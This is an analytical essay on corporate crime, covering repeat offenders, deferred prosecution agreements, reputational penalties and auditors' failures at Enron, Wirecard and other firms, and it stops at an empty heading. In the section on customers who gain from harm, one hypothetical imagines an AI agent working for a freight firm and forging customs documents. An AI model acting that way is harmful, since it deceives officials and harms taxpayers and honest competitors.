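Large companies also have more employees and sites, so they would return to court more often even if their people were as honest as anyone else's. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this in a review of 33 studies that each covered at least five years of violations. In one study of American paper, oil and steel companies, those with more facilities had more environmental violations but a lower rate of them.

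The review found that a few companies commit a large share of the recorded offences. One study it covered followed 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013 and counted alleged cases of accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive conduct and pollution. Nearly 85% of the companies never or almost never offended, 12.5% offended occasionally, and 2.9%, or about 100 companies, offended often. Even the frequent offenders offended less over time.

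Offending looks much more common in a study of 567 Dutch companies that handle dangerous chemicals. Inspectors recorded 11,079 violations in about 15 years, and 11% of the companies committed a third of them. Dutch inspectors visit these plants and check them against a list of requirements, while the American study counted only cases that officials had brought. The share of companies found to break the law therefore depends heavily on who checks and what they record.

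The sociologist Edwin Sutherland started this line of research with a 1949 study of 70 of the largest US corporations. He traced court and agency decisions against them over an average of 45 years. Most had broken the law at least once, some so often that he compared them to habitual criminals. These companies look far worse than the 85% that hardly ever offended, but Sutherland studied only giants and followed them for much longer. A company with a 5% chance of an adverse decision each year would have a 60% chance of at least one over 18 years and a 90% chance over 45.

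Kluin and colleagues found mixed evidence that punishment prevents further offences. Three of the studies linked new laws or criminal sanctions to less reoffending, while two studies of environmental violations found little effect. In a study of workplace safety, individual companies had fewer violations over time, although those with more past violations than their competitors also had more later ones. Comparing companies only with their competitors can therefore make enforcement look ineffective even when companies improve after a penalty.

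### Measuring misconduct without prosecutors

Nearly all of these studies count offences that officials acted on, so a change in enforcement can look like a change in behaviour. The US government publishes yearly figures for murder and robbery but none for corporate crime. Lund and Sarin therefore found three substitute measures that didn't depend on prosecutors.

| Measure | Trend | Another possible reason for the rise |
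|---|---|---|
| Banks' reports of suspicious transactions that involve their own insiders | Up, 2012–2019 | Closer supervision after 2008 made banks quicker to report |
| Customers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Up for everything except mortgages, 2014–2019 | The bureau opened in 2011, and customers were still discovering it |
| Whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets | Up in nearly every year, 2011–2018 | Tipsters can earn 10% to 30% of a large recovery, and the rewards became better known |

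Reporting can rise even when crime does not. After the Patriot Act of 2001, banks filed many more reports of suspicious transactions, although the act had not changed the rules for banks. The reports are also a weak measure of corporate crime because an insider under suspicion may be stealing from the bank rather than committing crimes on its behalf.

Lund and Sarin's best reply is that mortgage complaints fell after July 2016. If customers were getting used to the complaints system, complaints about every product should have risen. But Lund and Sarin admit that mortgage complaints may have fallen because fewer people were behind on their payments. The three measures are consistent with a rise in misconduct, but none of them can distinguish that from a rise in reporting. They don't claim to have measured the crime rate, and their main recommendation is that the government start measuring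 it.

### What followed deferred prosecutions

A company that signs a deferred or non-prosecution agreement avoids conviction if it keeps to the terms for a set period, usually two or three years. Prosecutors can generally decide on their own whether the company has broken the terms.

Prosecutors adopted these agreements partly because they feared that a conviction would destroy a company, as many people believed one had destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff checked what became of 54 public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Five failed, and he attributed none of the failures to the conviction. Prosecutors may, however, have spared the companies that a conviction would have ruined.

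Claypool (2019), in *Soft on Corporate Crime*, examined 535 of these agreements for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for tougher enforcement. He found 38 companies that faced a new federal criminal case after signing one, and 24 of them received at least one further agreement. All but two had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Prosecutors had punished a company for breaching its agreement only seven times, four times by extending the agreement and three times by prosecuting. (They later decided that Boeing had breached one too.)

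Claypool's count can't support his conclusion that the agreements don't work, because he has no comparison group to show whether convicted companies did any better. The 38 companies signed 78 of the agreements. At least about 8% of the companies that signed an agreement therefore faced a new case, and the share was higher if some of the other companies signed more than one. His total also includes 81 Swiss banks that signed under a special tax programme. In 2015, 75 of them signed, which explains most of that year's peak of 101 agreements.

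A company can be punished again for offences that predate its first punishment, as the British bank HSBC was. In 2012 HSBC admitted helping to launder money for drug cartels, paid $1.9 billion and signed a five-year agreement. Five weeks after that agreement expired, the bank signed another over fraud in currency trading, and in 2019 a third over helping American clients evade taxes. Lund and Sarin take this as evidence that the agreements failed to deter. But HSBC's traders committed the currency fraud in 2010 and 2011, and the tax offences ended in 2010, so the 2012 agreement could not have deterred either. HSBC was a frequent offender, but these cases don't show how it behaved after its first punishment.

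### Agreements compared with guilty pleas

The accounting researcher Syrena Shirley (2023) collected 212 settlements between American public companies and federal prosecutors from 2001 to 2018. The companies pleaded guilty in 85 of them and reached deferred or non-prosecution agreements in the other 127. About 12% of the companies settled more than once. This is lower than Lund and Sarin's 19%, partly because Shirley left out foreign companies such as HSBC.

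Shirley estimated how the yearly probability of misconduct changed after a company's first settlement, allowing for differences between companies and between years. The table gives these changes in percentage points. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large between the two groups if the form of settlement made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Later misconduct | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | p-value of the gap |
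|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crime, all companies | −14 | +2 | 0.04 |
| Federal crime, financial offenders only | −18 | −21 | 0.89 |
| SEC accounting case, all companies | −8 | 0 | 0.12 |
| SEC accounting case, financial offenders only | −10 | +8 | below 0.01 |
| Regulatory violation, all companies | +7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Regulatory violation, financial offenders only | +9 | +15 | 0.31 |

The first row appears to favour the agreements, but the drop of 14 points partly results from how the companies were selected. Every company is in the sample because it committed a crime, and that crime falls in the years before its first settlement. Offending will therefore seem to decline afterwards even if the settlement had no effect.

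This problem could also distort the comparison between companies that signed agreements and those that pleaded guilty, because the two groups committed mostly different kinds of crime. Agreements settled 93 of the 111 financial cases, while guilty pleas settled 30 of the 34 environmental ones. A five-year bribery scheme takes up more of the earlier period than a single oil spill, so its end looks like a bigger improvement. When Shirley compared only financial offenders, the gap in later federal crime disappeared, but only 18 of them had pleaded guilty, so the estimate for those companies is very imprecise.

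She writes in her summary that companies with agreements were more likely to commit regulatory violations than companies that pleaded guilty, but her results are weaker than this implies. The p-value for the gap is 0.12, and among financial offenders, the companies that pleaded guilty were more likely to commit violations. The clearest result in favour of agreements is that financial offenders who signed them faced fewer SEC accounting cases. She found no significant extra benefit from requiring a compliance programme or an independent monitor. She also warns that prosecutors don't reveal why they choose one kind of settlement over another, so unseen differences between the companies may explain her results. Her paper gives little support to Claypool's view that agreements fail where convictions would succeed, or to the Justice Department's claims that agreements transform companies.

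### Who bears the punishment

Fines imposed through agreements and guilty pleas fall on shareholders, a weakness the railroad's lawyers pointed out in 1909. Suppose a sales manager owns 0.01% of the shares, and a fraud that earns him a $50,000 bonus later costs the company a $100 million fine. His share of the fine is $10,000. The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argue that, for this reason, fines alone can't deter companies and the state must also punish individuals. They see fines mainly as a way to make companies find the culprits and hand them over.

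Shareholders could insist on better controls, but Lund and Sarin doubt they will, because each owns too little to make the effort worthwhile and many bought their shares after the crime. The share price usually falls when prosecutors file charges but soon recovers, and it tends to rise when the company announces the fine, because the uncertainty is over.

Prosecutors charged individuals in only 23 of 66 settlements with financial institutions between 2001 and 2014, and in none of the cases about banks' duties to prevent money laundering. Wells Fargo dismissed 5,300 mostly junior employees over the unauthorised accounts. No senior executive pleaded guilty to a crime until 2023, when the former head of its retail bank did so. She received probation.

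Charging only junior staff would punish people who were often under pressure from above, but existing law makes it hard to prosecute executives. Lund and Sarin therefore propose a new offence for senior executives who know of a crime lower in the company and contribute to it by acting or failing to act. Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill would go further and cover negligent executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Critics object that criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, which negligence lacks.

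In some recent cases, prosecutors have pursued individuals rather than companies. In December 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the importer MGI International, while its former chief operating officer pleaded guilty to a smuggling conspiracy, according to Dechert's *Federal Criminal Fraud Enforcement at an Inflection Point*. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* reports that the department's foreign bribery enforcement in the second quarter of 2026 mainly targeted individuals. A few cases can't show whether executives now face a greater risk overall.

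### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counted 74 corporate resolutions in 2025, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. Resolutions include guilty pleas, deferred and non-prosecution agreements, and decisions to close a case without charges. Companies paid about $4.4 billion in 2025, roughly half the 2024 total. The Justice Department also ended several monitorships early. Gibson Dunn, which defends companies in such cases, thinks it is too soon to judge the new administration's effect because investigations take years.

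Counts vary widely by source and are not directly comparable. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, found only 34 resolutions in 2025, 21 of them guilty pleas. The news site Common Dreams quoted a *Wall Street Journal* count from July 2026 of 12 guilty pleas and at least six deferred prosecution agreements so far that year.

Policy on repeat offenders has been cautious even under administrations that promised to be tougher. Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* criticizes the Biden Justice Department for saying only that it would "disfavor" successive agreements with the same company. If prosecutors now bring fewer cases, the number of repeat offenders in court records will probably fall even if companies behave as before, so a drop in that number would not show that companies had improved.

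## When investors and customers punish misconduct

Companies that federal prosecutors pursued more than once paid penalties averaging only 0.42% of their stock market value. They could lose far more if customers, lenders and investors stopped trusting them, a loss economists call a reputational penalty.

### Estimating the cost of lost trust

To estimate a reputational penalty, economists measure how far a company's shares fall when its misconduct becomes known. They subtract any part of the fall that has another explanation and treat the remainder as lost trust.

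Suppose a company worth $1 billion admits that it overstated its assets by $50 million. Its shares fall 42% on a day when the whole market falls 2%, so the news cost shareholders about $400 million. Some of that loss only corrects a price that was too high. If similar companies trade at twice the value of the assets in their accounts, the overstatement had added $100 million to the company's market value. The company later pays a $15 million fine and $25 million to settle investor lawsuits.

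$400 million − $100 million − $15 million − $25 million = $260 million

The remaining $260 million is the estimated reputational penalty, six and a half times the legal penalty. It represents the damage investors expect as customers buy elsewhere, suppliers want cash in advance and lenders charge more interest.

The estimate is a remainder, so any error in the other figures changes it. If investors expected $100 million in fines and settlements, rather than the $40 million the company eventually paid, only $200 million of the fall came from lost trust. The remainder also includes costs that have little to do with trust, such as the time managers spend on the investigation.

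### Companies that misstated their accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to federal enforcement actions over misstated accounts. They found 585 cases from 1978 to 2002, of which 384 had enough data to split up the losses. Shares in those companies fell by an average of 38%, summed over the days with news of each case. Shareholders lost $152.5 billion in total.

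| Source of the loss | Billions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of inflated share prices | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Settlements of investors' lawsuits | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Lost trust (the remainder) | 101.5 | 66.6% |

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from lost trust. Lost trust therefore cost about seven and a half times as much as the legal penalties.

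Karpoff and colleagues calculated that even if the companies had spent as much on lawyers as on fines and settlements, lost trust would still have cost them about six and a half times as much as the fines and settlements. But a few giant companies account for most of the total. The average company lost $397 million and the median $21.5 million, and the method found no loss of trust at 78 of the 384 companies. Lost trust made up a larger share of the loss at companies that spent money on research or owned a lot of intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Customers of such companies often rely on promises that are hard to write into a contract.

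Cases serious enough for federal enforcement may be unusually damaging. Haslem, Hutton and Smith, who studied a much broader set of corporate lawsuits, found smaller reputational losses.

### Companies that polluted

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, asked whether polluters face similar penalties. An earlier paper, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, describes typical cases. In 1980, for instance, prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving the EPA false data about how much carbon tetrachloride it had released into a West Virginia river.

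The 2005 paper covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. According to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of the paper, shares fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when a newspaper first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% on news of formal charges. In the 148 cases with information on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value but shares fell by only 0.62%, so there was no further loss to attribute to lost trust.

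Some of those cases first appeared in the newspaper when the company settled, and investors may already have known about them by then. With those cases excluded, lost trust made up about a fifth of the fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Even if it was accurate, a fifth of a fall of under 2% is tiny compared with what companies lost for misstating their accounts. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by legal and regulatory penalties, not by reputation.

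*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this result with the original data and then repeated the study on more recent violations. Share prices fell even less than in the original sample, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

### Harm to trading partners and harm to strangers

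The usual explanation for the difference is that the two kinds of offence have different victims. A company that misstates its accounts deceives investors and lenders whose money it will need again. They can protect themselves by demanding better terms or walking away. Karpoff and colleagues contrast this with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they aren't customers, so they have no business to withdraw. The company's customers could take their business elsewhere, but the dumping doesn't make their plated parts worse.

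Comparing the two Karpoff studies is an imperfect test of this explanation. The accounting study added up share-price falls from several announcements, while the pollution study counted only the two days around the first report, which probably exaggerates the gap. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses a cleaner test from Britain. Until about 2011, British financial regulators did not announce a case until they had finished it and set the penalty, and investors almost never sued afterwards. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its full legal cost from the same announcement.

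Companies suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the size of their fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt people who didn't trade with the company, such as the victims of crimes whose proceeds a bank had failed to screen, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Armour and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that share prices fell only because the company would lose profits by stopping the offence.

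*Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?* (Engelen, Enneking and colleagues, 2025) examines accusations that companies took part in abuses such as forced labour. These accusations hardly ever led to legal sanctions, so any fall in the share price would have been almost purely reputational. The study found no effect on share prices, though there was some reason to expect one because many more investors now say they care about how companies behave. It also tested whether heavier media coverage, clear blame, reports from campaign groups or social media attention made a difference.

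If these findings are right, legal penalties need to be much larger when the victims are strangers to the company. Suppose that two offences each do $100 million of harm and that the authorities catch every offender. If a company that defrauds its customers will lose $70 million because people trust it less, a legal penalty of $30 million is enough to make it bear the full cost of the harm. A polluter that loses no trust needs a penalty of $100 million. A companion column to the British study, published on the economics site VoxEU, argues that regulators should set much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

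### Boycotts, protests and resignations

People sometimes punish companies for harming strangers. In 1995 German drivers boycotted Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. The British government had approved the plan, but Shell abandoned it within weeks. Drivers could join the boycott just by using a different petrol station, and Shell could end it with one decision. Few cases are so simple. An electroplating company, for example, sells to other manufacturers, and most people have never heard of it.

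Protests can affect share prices too. Engelen and colleagues cite research by King and Soule, which found that each extra paragraph in the *New York Times* about a protest against a company was associated with a 0.1% fall in its share price. At that rate, ten paragraphs would mean a loss of about $100 million for a $10 billion company. Later research suggests the effect may not last.

Customers' anger may not last either. Griffith University's *When scandal doesn’t hurt enough* describes a study of Japanese companies whose profitability fell after a scandal as customers went elsewhere. The drop was smaller with each further scandal at the same company. Customers may have stopped paying attention, had few alternatives or come to see misconduct as normal.

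Employees are also trading partners, and they may react to harm that doesn't affect them. A Cornell University study, reported in *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026), found that workers became more likely to quit after their employer committed violations ranging from fraud to environmental damage. Departures rose faster when penalties came close together or involved a new type of violation. Because the study includes fraud, it doesn't show how many people leave over pollution alone, but it does weaken the claim that only direct victims react. Companies with fewer employees have less to fear from resignations.

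### When customers gain from the harm

Reputation disciplines a company least when its customers benefit from the harm it does to others. Suppose a freight firm, or an AI agent working for it, forges customs documents. Its customers get their goods sooner and pay less duty, while taxpayers and honest competitors lose. A customer who learns of the forgery has no selfish reason to leave, and might even recommend the firm. In an early version of the British study (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011), fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices.

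Customers could still have reasons to leave a firm that lies to customs. They might suspect that it also lies about its fees, but only if they think a firm that deceives officials would deceive its customers too. Their other reason would be fear of the law, since officials might seize the goods or pursue the importer for unpaid duty.

Volkswagen is a real but mixed example. Its diesel cars had software that switched the emission controls fully on only during official tests. Drivers got good performance and fuel economy, while everyone else breathed the exhaust. When American regulators exposed the cheating in September 2015, the shares lost about a third of their value, or roughly €25 billion, in two trading days. Although this looks like severe punishment for harming strangers, the subtraction method leaves nothing for lost trust, as in the pollution cases, because fines, compensation and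 repairs eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. The drivers were victims too, since many had paid extra for a car advertised as clean, and its resale value fell. Even so, the Volkswagen group sold more vehicles in 2016 than any other carmaker.

### How far to trust share prices

A fall in the share price reflects only what investors expect, and they may panic or fail to foresee a boycott. Karpoff and colleagues assume that investors' guesses about fines are right on average, so they can use the fines that companies eventually paid. If investors usually underestimate what polluters will pay, subtracting those fines from the fall in share value would hide a real loss of trust. This might partly explain why polluters' shares fell by less than their legal costs.

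Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs, whose work Karpoff and colleagues cite, found that reputational losses after several types of misconduct matched lower earnings and higher financing costs in the following years, so investors were at least partly right. This is hard to reconcile with the quick recovery in share prices that Lund and Sarin describe, as is the further 4.9% that shares lost on average on the day an accounting case was resolved. Both accounts may be true, because Lund and Sarin were describing all kinds of corporate crime, most of which didn't involve deceiving shareholders. We can't learn much from either about the share price five years later. Enforcement in the accounting cases lasted more than four years on average, and over that long a period, other news would obscure the effect.

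A fall in share price may deter misconduct almost as well when investors overreact as when they are right. A chief executive who owns $20 million of shares loses $7.6 million if they fall by 38% and she sells before the price recovers. Deterrence depends more on whether she expects the misconduct to come out while she still owns the shares. Shapira and Zingales argue that reputation deters when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when it is delayed, dispersed and only probable. The harm from chemical pollution such as DuPont's is usually of the second kind.

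These estimates also come only from companies whose misconduct became public. A manager deciding whether to falsify the accounts would discount the loss by the chance of discovery, as with a fine. If that chance is one in ten, a 38% fall is an expected loss of only 3.8%.

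## How auditors missed major frauds, from Enron to Wirecard

The chance that false accounts are discovered depends partly on the external auditor, an outside accounting firm that gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated. Investors and lenders can't inspect a company's bank accounts and warehouses themselves, so they rely on the auditor's opinion. In five of the largest accounting frauds since 2000, the auditor signed off on the accounts year after year.

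### What an external audit involves

A company's managers write its accounts. The auditor checks them and states whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or lies large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors often put the threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company earning $200 million they may tolerate errors that add up to less than $10 million. The work has five main parts:

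1. **Risk assessment.** The auditors study how the company earns money and decide where its accounts are most likely to be wrong.
2. **Tests of controls.** They check whether the company's own safeguards work, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. If the safeguards work, the auditors check fewer transactions themselves.
3. **Sampling.** They pick some transactions and ask for the invoices, contracts and delivery notes behind them.
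4. **Confirmations.** They write to banks, customers and lenders and ask them to confirm a balance directly.
5. **The opinion.** If satisfied, they issue an unqualified or "clean" opinion. Otherwise they can list exceptions, state that the accounts are wrong, or refuse to give an opinion.

An unqualified opinion offers reasonable assurance, which the profession defines as high but not absolute. It can't be absolute partly because auditors check only a sample of transactions. If 1% of a company's invoices are fake, a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one fake, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But a larger sample helps only if the auditors can recognise a fake. If managers have forged a convincing contract and delivery note for every fake invoice, checking more invoices against those documents won't expose the fraud.

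Confirmations can avoid this problem because the evidence doesn't pass through the company. Suppose a company reports $50 million in a bank account. The auditor looks up the bank's address, writes to ask for the balance, and gets the reply directly from the bank. The check loses most of its value if the company supplies the address, posts the letter or hands over the reply.

Companies pay their own auditors. Shareholders or a committee of the board formally choose the auditor, but managers usually have a say and may also buy tax advice or consulting from the same firm. This is an agency problem, since the auditor works for the benefit of investors but keeps the job only if the client is content. But clients also pay for an audit firm's credibility, so a firm can lose other clients after a public failure.

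| Company | Collapse | Auditor | Main deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (US) | 2001 | Arthur Andersen | Debts and losses moved to outside entities |
| WorldCom (US) | 2002 | Arthur Andersen | Running costs recorded as assets |
| Parmalat (Italy) | 2003 | Grant Thornton and Deloitte | €3.95 billion in a non-existent bank account |
| Satyam (India) | 2009 | Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) | About $1 billion of invented cash |
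| Wirecard (Germany) | 2020 | EY | €1.9 billion in untraceable trustee accounts |

### Enron

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, hid debts and losses in special purpose entities, companies set up for a single purpose. American rules let Enron leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had invested at least 3% of the value of its assets. An entity with $100 million in assets therefore needed only $3 million from an outsider. It could borrow the other $97 million, and none of that debt would appear on Enron's balance sheet.

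Some of the entities failed even this test. Enron set up Chewco in 1997 to buy out a partner in a joint investment. Much of Chewco's supposedly independent money came from Barclays, but part of that money was never at risk, because the joint investment put up $6.6 million in cash as collateral. Other entities, the Raptors, promised to cover Enron's losses on its investments. Their main asset was Enron's own shares, so Enron was insuring itself. An inquiry by Enron's board later found that the Raptors had helped the company hide about $1 billion of losses in little more than a year. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran partnerships that did business with Enron, and made at least $30 million from them.

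Andersen needed to check whether each entity had a real outside investor with money at risk. It said that Enron had withheld the document about Chewco's collateral, which is a reasonable excuse for missing the problem there. It had less excuse for the Raptors because it had advised on them. Andersen billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its regular audit fee. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's methods, and the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

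Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $25 million for the audit. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client and decided to keep it. One of them noted afterwards that the fees might reach $100 million a year.

Outsiders were the first to question Enron's accounts. Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), doubted its profits, and in March 2001 the *Fortune* reporter Bethany McLean asked in print how the company made its money. In August an Enron vice-president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman that accounting scandals could ruin the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships in October, and the SEC opened an inquiry. Enron then cut its past profits by almost $600 million and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

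### WorldCom

WorldCom's fraud was much simpler. The company carried long-distance calls and paid other telephone companies to use their networks. These payments, called line costs, were its largest expense. When sales weakened, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had his staff record part of the line costs as investments in equipment.

An expense reduces profit at once, but a company spreads the cost of an asset over the years it expects to use the asset. If WorldCom moved $1 billion of line costs into an asset account and spread them over ten years, it counted only $100 million of them as costs that year and reported $900 million more profit. The company made $3.8 billion of these entries over five quarters, and investigators later put the whole fraud at about $11 billion.

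An auditor could have caught this by picking a few large additions to the asset accounts and asking for the invoices, which did not exist because WorldCom had bought nothing. Andersen relied heavily on comparing each quarter's figures with earlier ones, but Sullivan had adjusted the figures to hold line costs steady at about 42% of revenue. WorldCom also refused Andersen's requests to see its general ledger, the master record of every entry, and Andersen accepted the refusal. Andersen had rated WorldCom a maximum-risk client but did not plan a correspondingly tougher audit.

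WorldCom's own employees found the fraud. Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit, the department that checks a company's records for its board. In May and June 2002 her team searched the ledger, often at night to avoid notice, and found billions of dollars in assets with no paperwork. Sullivan asked her to postpone the work. Cooper instead went to the head of the board's audit committee and to KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen. WorldCom announced the false entries on 25 June and filed for bankruptcy in July.

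### The end of Arthur Andersen

By then a jury had convicted Andersen of obstructing an official proceeding, not of bad auditing. In October 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron, an in-house lawyer reminded the audit team of the firm's policy on destroying documents. The lead partner, David Duncan, told his staff to follow the policy, and they shredded files until the SEC sent a subpoena in November. The firm was convicted on 15 June 2002 and stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August, after almost 90 years in business.

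The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005 because the judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting legally. The Court held that the law required people to know they were doing wrong. The ruling came too late to help the firm's 85,000 former staff. Many clients had left before the verdict, some when the shredding became known in January 2002 and more after the indictment in March, so the conviction alone did not destroy the firm. But it removed any hope of recovery, because a felon could not audit listed companies without the SEC's permission.

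Andersen's case also shows that an ordinary penalty may achieve little. In June 2001 the firm paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of the rubbish collector Waste Management, then the largest such penalty against an accounting firm. Four months later its staff were shredding Enron files. The frauds it missed at Enron and WorldCom were already under way when it paid, so the settlement could not have deterred the first lapses, but it didn't stop the firm from making things worse.

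### Parmalat

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, reported that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat had €3.95 billion at Bank of America in New York, but the account did not exist.

Grant Thornton, which audited Bonlat, wrote to the bank, but the request went out through Parmalat's own mail system, where employees could intercept it. They forged a reply by copying the bank's letterhead onto a letter and running it through a fax machine to make it look authentic. Deloitte, which audited the group as a whole, relied on Grant Thornton's work on Bonlat.

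Parmalat kept borrowing although it supposedly had billions in cash, and analysts at Merrill Lynch questioned this in 2002. In the autumn of 2003, Deloitte refused to vouch for a large investment in an offshore fund. In December, Parmalat struggled to repay a €150 million bond despite its reported cash. Within days, Bank of America stated that a letter confirming much of that cash was a forgery. Accountants who later examined the books found debts of about €14 billion, roughly eight times what Parmalat had reported.

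### Satyam

Satyam was one of India's largest software companies. In January 2009 its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, wrote to the board that 50.4 billion of the 53.6 billion rupees the company reported in cash and bank balances were fictitious. Staff had created thousands of false invoices for work Satyam had never done and forged bank statements to show customers paying them. The company had reported an operating margin of 24% for the latest quarter, when the actual margin was 3%.

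Satyam's auditors were Indian affiliates of PwC. The SEC, which had authority because Satyam's shares also traded in New York, found that the auditors had let Satyam's managers send the bank confirmation requests and collect the replies. Parmalat had exploited the same weakness six years earlier, and by 2009 every large audit firm knew about it. The affiliates paid $7.5 million to American regulators in 2011. In 2018 the Indian securities regulator banned the PwC network from auditing listed companies for two years, but an appeal tribunal cancelled the ban the following year.

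Nobody outside Satyam exposed the fraud in time, and the company won an award for excellence in corporate governance a few months before Raju confessed. He confessed after his last attempt to hide the fraud failed. He had tried to have Satyam pay $1.6 billion for two property companies that his family controlled, which would have replaced the imaginary cash with real assets. Investors revolted at the price and the deal collapsed.

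### How Wirecard appeared to make money

Wirecard began in 1999 by processing payments for gambling and pornography websites. By September 2018 it was worth about €24 billion and had replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies.

Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from countries where it had no licence to process card payments. Wirecard said that three partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines handled the payments and owed it commission. It said the commission stayed in accounts managed by a trustee, as a guarantee in case merchants' customers demanded refunds. This arrangement explained why a company reporting large profits kept having to borrow, and it left few traces in Wirecard's own bank accounts for an auditor to check.

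EY audited Wirecard from 2009 to 2019 and gave it unqualified opinions until the final year, according to Heise's *Wirecard scandal*. The decisive check on the trustee accounts was to ask the bank that supposedly held them. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for several years EY had not asked the bank, OCBC in Singapore, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2016, an EY employee warned that senior Wirecard managers might have committed fraud in India. EY's own investigators looked into this until Wirecard ended the project in 2018. Martin Wambach, an auditor who examined EY's work for a German parliamentary inquiry, concluded that EY had overlooked warning signs of fraud and relied too much on what managers told it.

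### Critics, regulators and the special audit

The *Financial Times* started questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, in a series called House of Wirecard, according to a timeline by the law firm Leigh Day. In 2016 short sellers published a report accusing the company of money laundering. The German financial regulator, BaFin, investigated the short sellers for market manipulation.

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard staff in Singapore had forged and backdated contracts. The report used documents that Pav Gill, a lawyer in the Singapore office, had given the paper with his mother's help. Wirecard's shares fell sharply. In February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned new bets against the shares for two months. It had never before protected a single company in this way, and many investors took the ban as a sign that the accusations were false. In April BaFin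 filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists only in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

BaFin had some grounds for suspicion, because people had apparently bet against Wirecard shortly before damaging articles appeared. But short sellers can profit from true stories as well as false ones, so the trading did not show that the reporting was wrong. Baker McKenzie's *Wirecard litigation update* (2023) describes how four investors later sued BaFin for failing to prevent market manipulation at Wirecard. German courts rejected such claims because BaFin acts in the public interest and doesn't owe a duty to individual investors.

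In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal spreadsheets suggesting that many customers of the Dubai partner did not exist. Investors demanded an independent review, and Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit. Unlike EY's yearly audit, this one concentrated on the disputed business. KPMG asked for original bank records but could not get them. The Singaporean trustee had given up the role and did not cooperate, and Wirecard said that a lawyer in Manila had taken over the accounts.

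On 22 April 2020 Wirecard announced that KPMG's review had found no evidence of false accounting. Six days later KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether the partner business from 2016 to 2018 was real, or verify about €1 billion in the trustee accounts. Wirecard's announcement was misleading because KPMG had been unable to get the evidence needed to settle the matter.

### The collapse of June 2020

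The money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY had already received what appeared to be confirmations from the banks, but it checked again in June. Both banks replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a client. Each found that a junior employee had been involved in producing false papers.

On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not find evidence of €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the company's total assets. The chief executive, Markus Braun, resigned the next day. On 22 June Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and police soon arrested Braun. The company filed for insolvency on 25 June. Its shares had fallen from above €100 to a few euros in a week. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, who had overseen the Asian business, fled and is still missing.

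The *Financial Times* and its sources identified the fraud, but EY's refusal to sign Wirecard's accounts brought the company down. EY deserves some credit for this, though refusing several years earlier would have prevented much of the loss. In 2019 alone, Wirecard borrowed hundreds of millions of euros from lenders who could cite a clean audit.

### The sanctions against EY

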